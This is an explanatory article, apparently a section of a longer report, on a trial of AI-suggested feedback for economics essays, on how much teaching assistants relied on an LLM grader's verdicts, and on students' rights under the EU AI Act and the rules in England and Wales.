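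The trial covered 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each student wrote two essays and revised both after feedback. For the first essay, some assistants used FeedbackWriter and the others used the same screen without the AI. They swapped for the second essay, so each student got both kinds of feedback.

Essays improved more when the assistant had AI suggestions. Their average score rose from 47% in the first draft to 69% in the final draft, compared with 50% to 67% for essays with only human feedback. After adjusting for first-draft quality and other differences, the advantage was about 5 percentage points. The researchers put this at half a standard deviation, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. The gain was larger when assistants adopted more of the AI's critical comments.

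The assistants also wrote more comments with the AI, about 10.5 per student on the first essay compared with 6.6 without it, and 15.1 compared with 7.5 on the second. Comments written with AI help were more often specific enough to act on and less likely to give away the answer. Accuracy was similar, at 98% and 96%, so the suggestions don't seem to have led the assistants to pass on many more false statements.

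AI assistance improved the feedback and the revised essays, but the assistants spent as long marking each essay as before. Students who received AI-assisted feedback also did no better on a quiz about the same economics after they handed in their revisions.

The measured improvement in the essays also depends on an LLM's judgement. The researchers scored the drafts with the same kind of GPT-4o procedure that had produced the suggestions, because the assistants' own scores differed too much from one another. Students who followed the AI's comments may therefore have been writing to suit the scorer. The researchers point out that the comments didn't contain the expected answers. An expert who checked 60 essays for them also agreed with 85% of the scorer's 2,100 judgements. That agreement is reasonable, but the scorer's errors could still have favoured the essays with AI feedback.

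The assistants agreed with the AI's verdict on 88.7% of rubric items and overruled it on about 11%. The expert had disagreed with the AI-based scorer on about 15%. The two figures come from different sets of essays and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the assistants missed some of the AI's errors, probably including the wrong "satisfied" verdicts that they found hard to notice.

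FeedbackWriter and the Greek experiment are therefore compatible. The Greek teachers had to undo a finished mark, and the experiment measured only how close they came to the fair one. The Michigan assistants were writing comments. They had top grades in the course and training in giving feedback, and they could see which sentences each suggestion was based on. A good suggestion could improve their feedback even if they missed some of the bad ones. The empty box may have made them think before accepting anything, but every assistant with AI help had it, so its effect is untested.

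A short-answer grader could show a teacher the answer, the rubric and the relevant words, and ask for a verdict before revealing its own. This would take the teacher about as long as marking the answer from scratch, so it makes sense only for a small share of answers. Including some answers that the grader passed with high confidence would also give the teacher a chance to find errors that no student will report.

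### Students' formal rights

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including software whose results steer a student's learning, so the Act can cover practice work as well as exams. Makers of high-risk software must design it so that people can oversee it, taking into account that people tend to rely too much on its output. If a school bases a decision on such software and the decision significantly affects a student, the student can ask for an explanation of the software's role. The Act doesn't give the student a right to a new mark, which depends on national law and the school's own rules. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for software of this kind, so a student who wants to rely on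 the Act will need to check which date applies.

Students in England and Wales generally can't challenge a mark just because they disagree with it. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints, can't consider matters of academic judgement. It defines these as matters where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe argues that universities could lose this protection if software does the marking, because the rule depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. The adjudicator can examine whether anyone did so, since that is a question of fact. No ruling has yet confirmed the argument. In one published case, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of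 how they had marked the work than to an AI detection tool's result. A marker who had started from a grade suggested by software would find it harder to give such an account.
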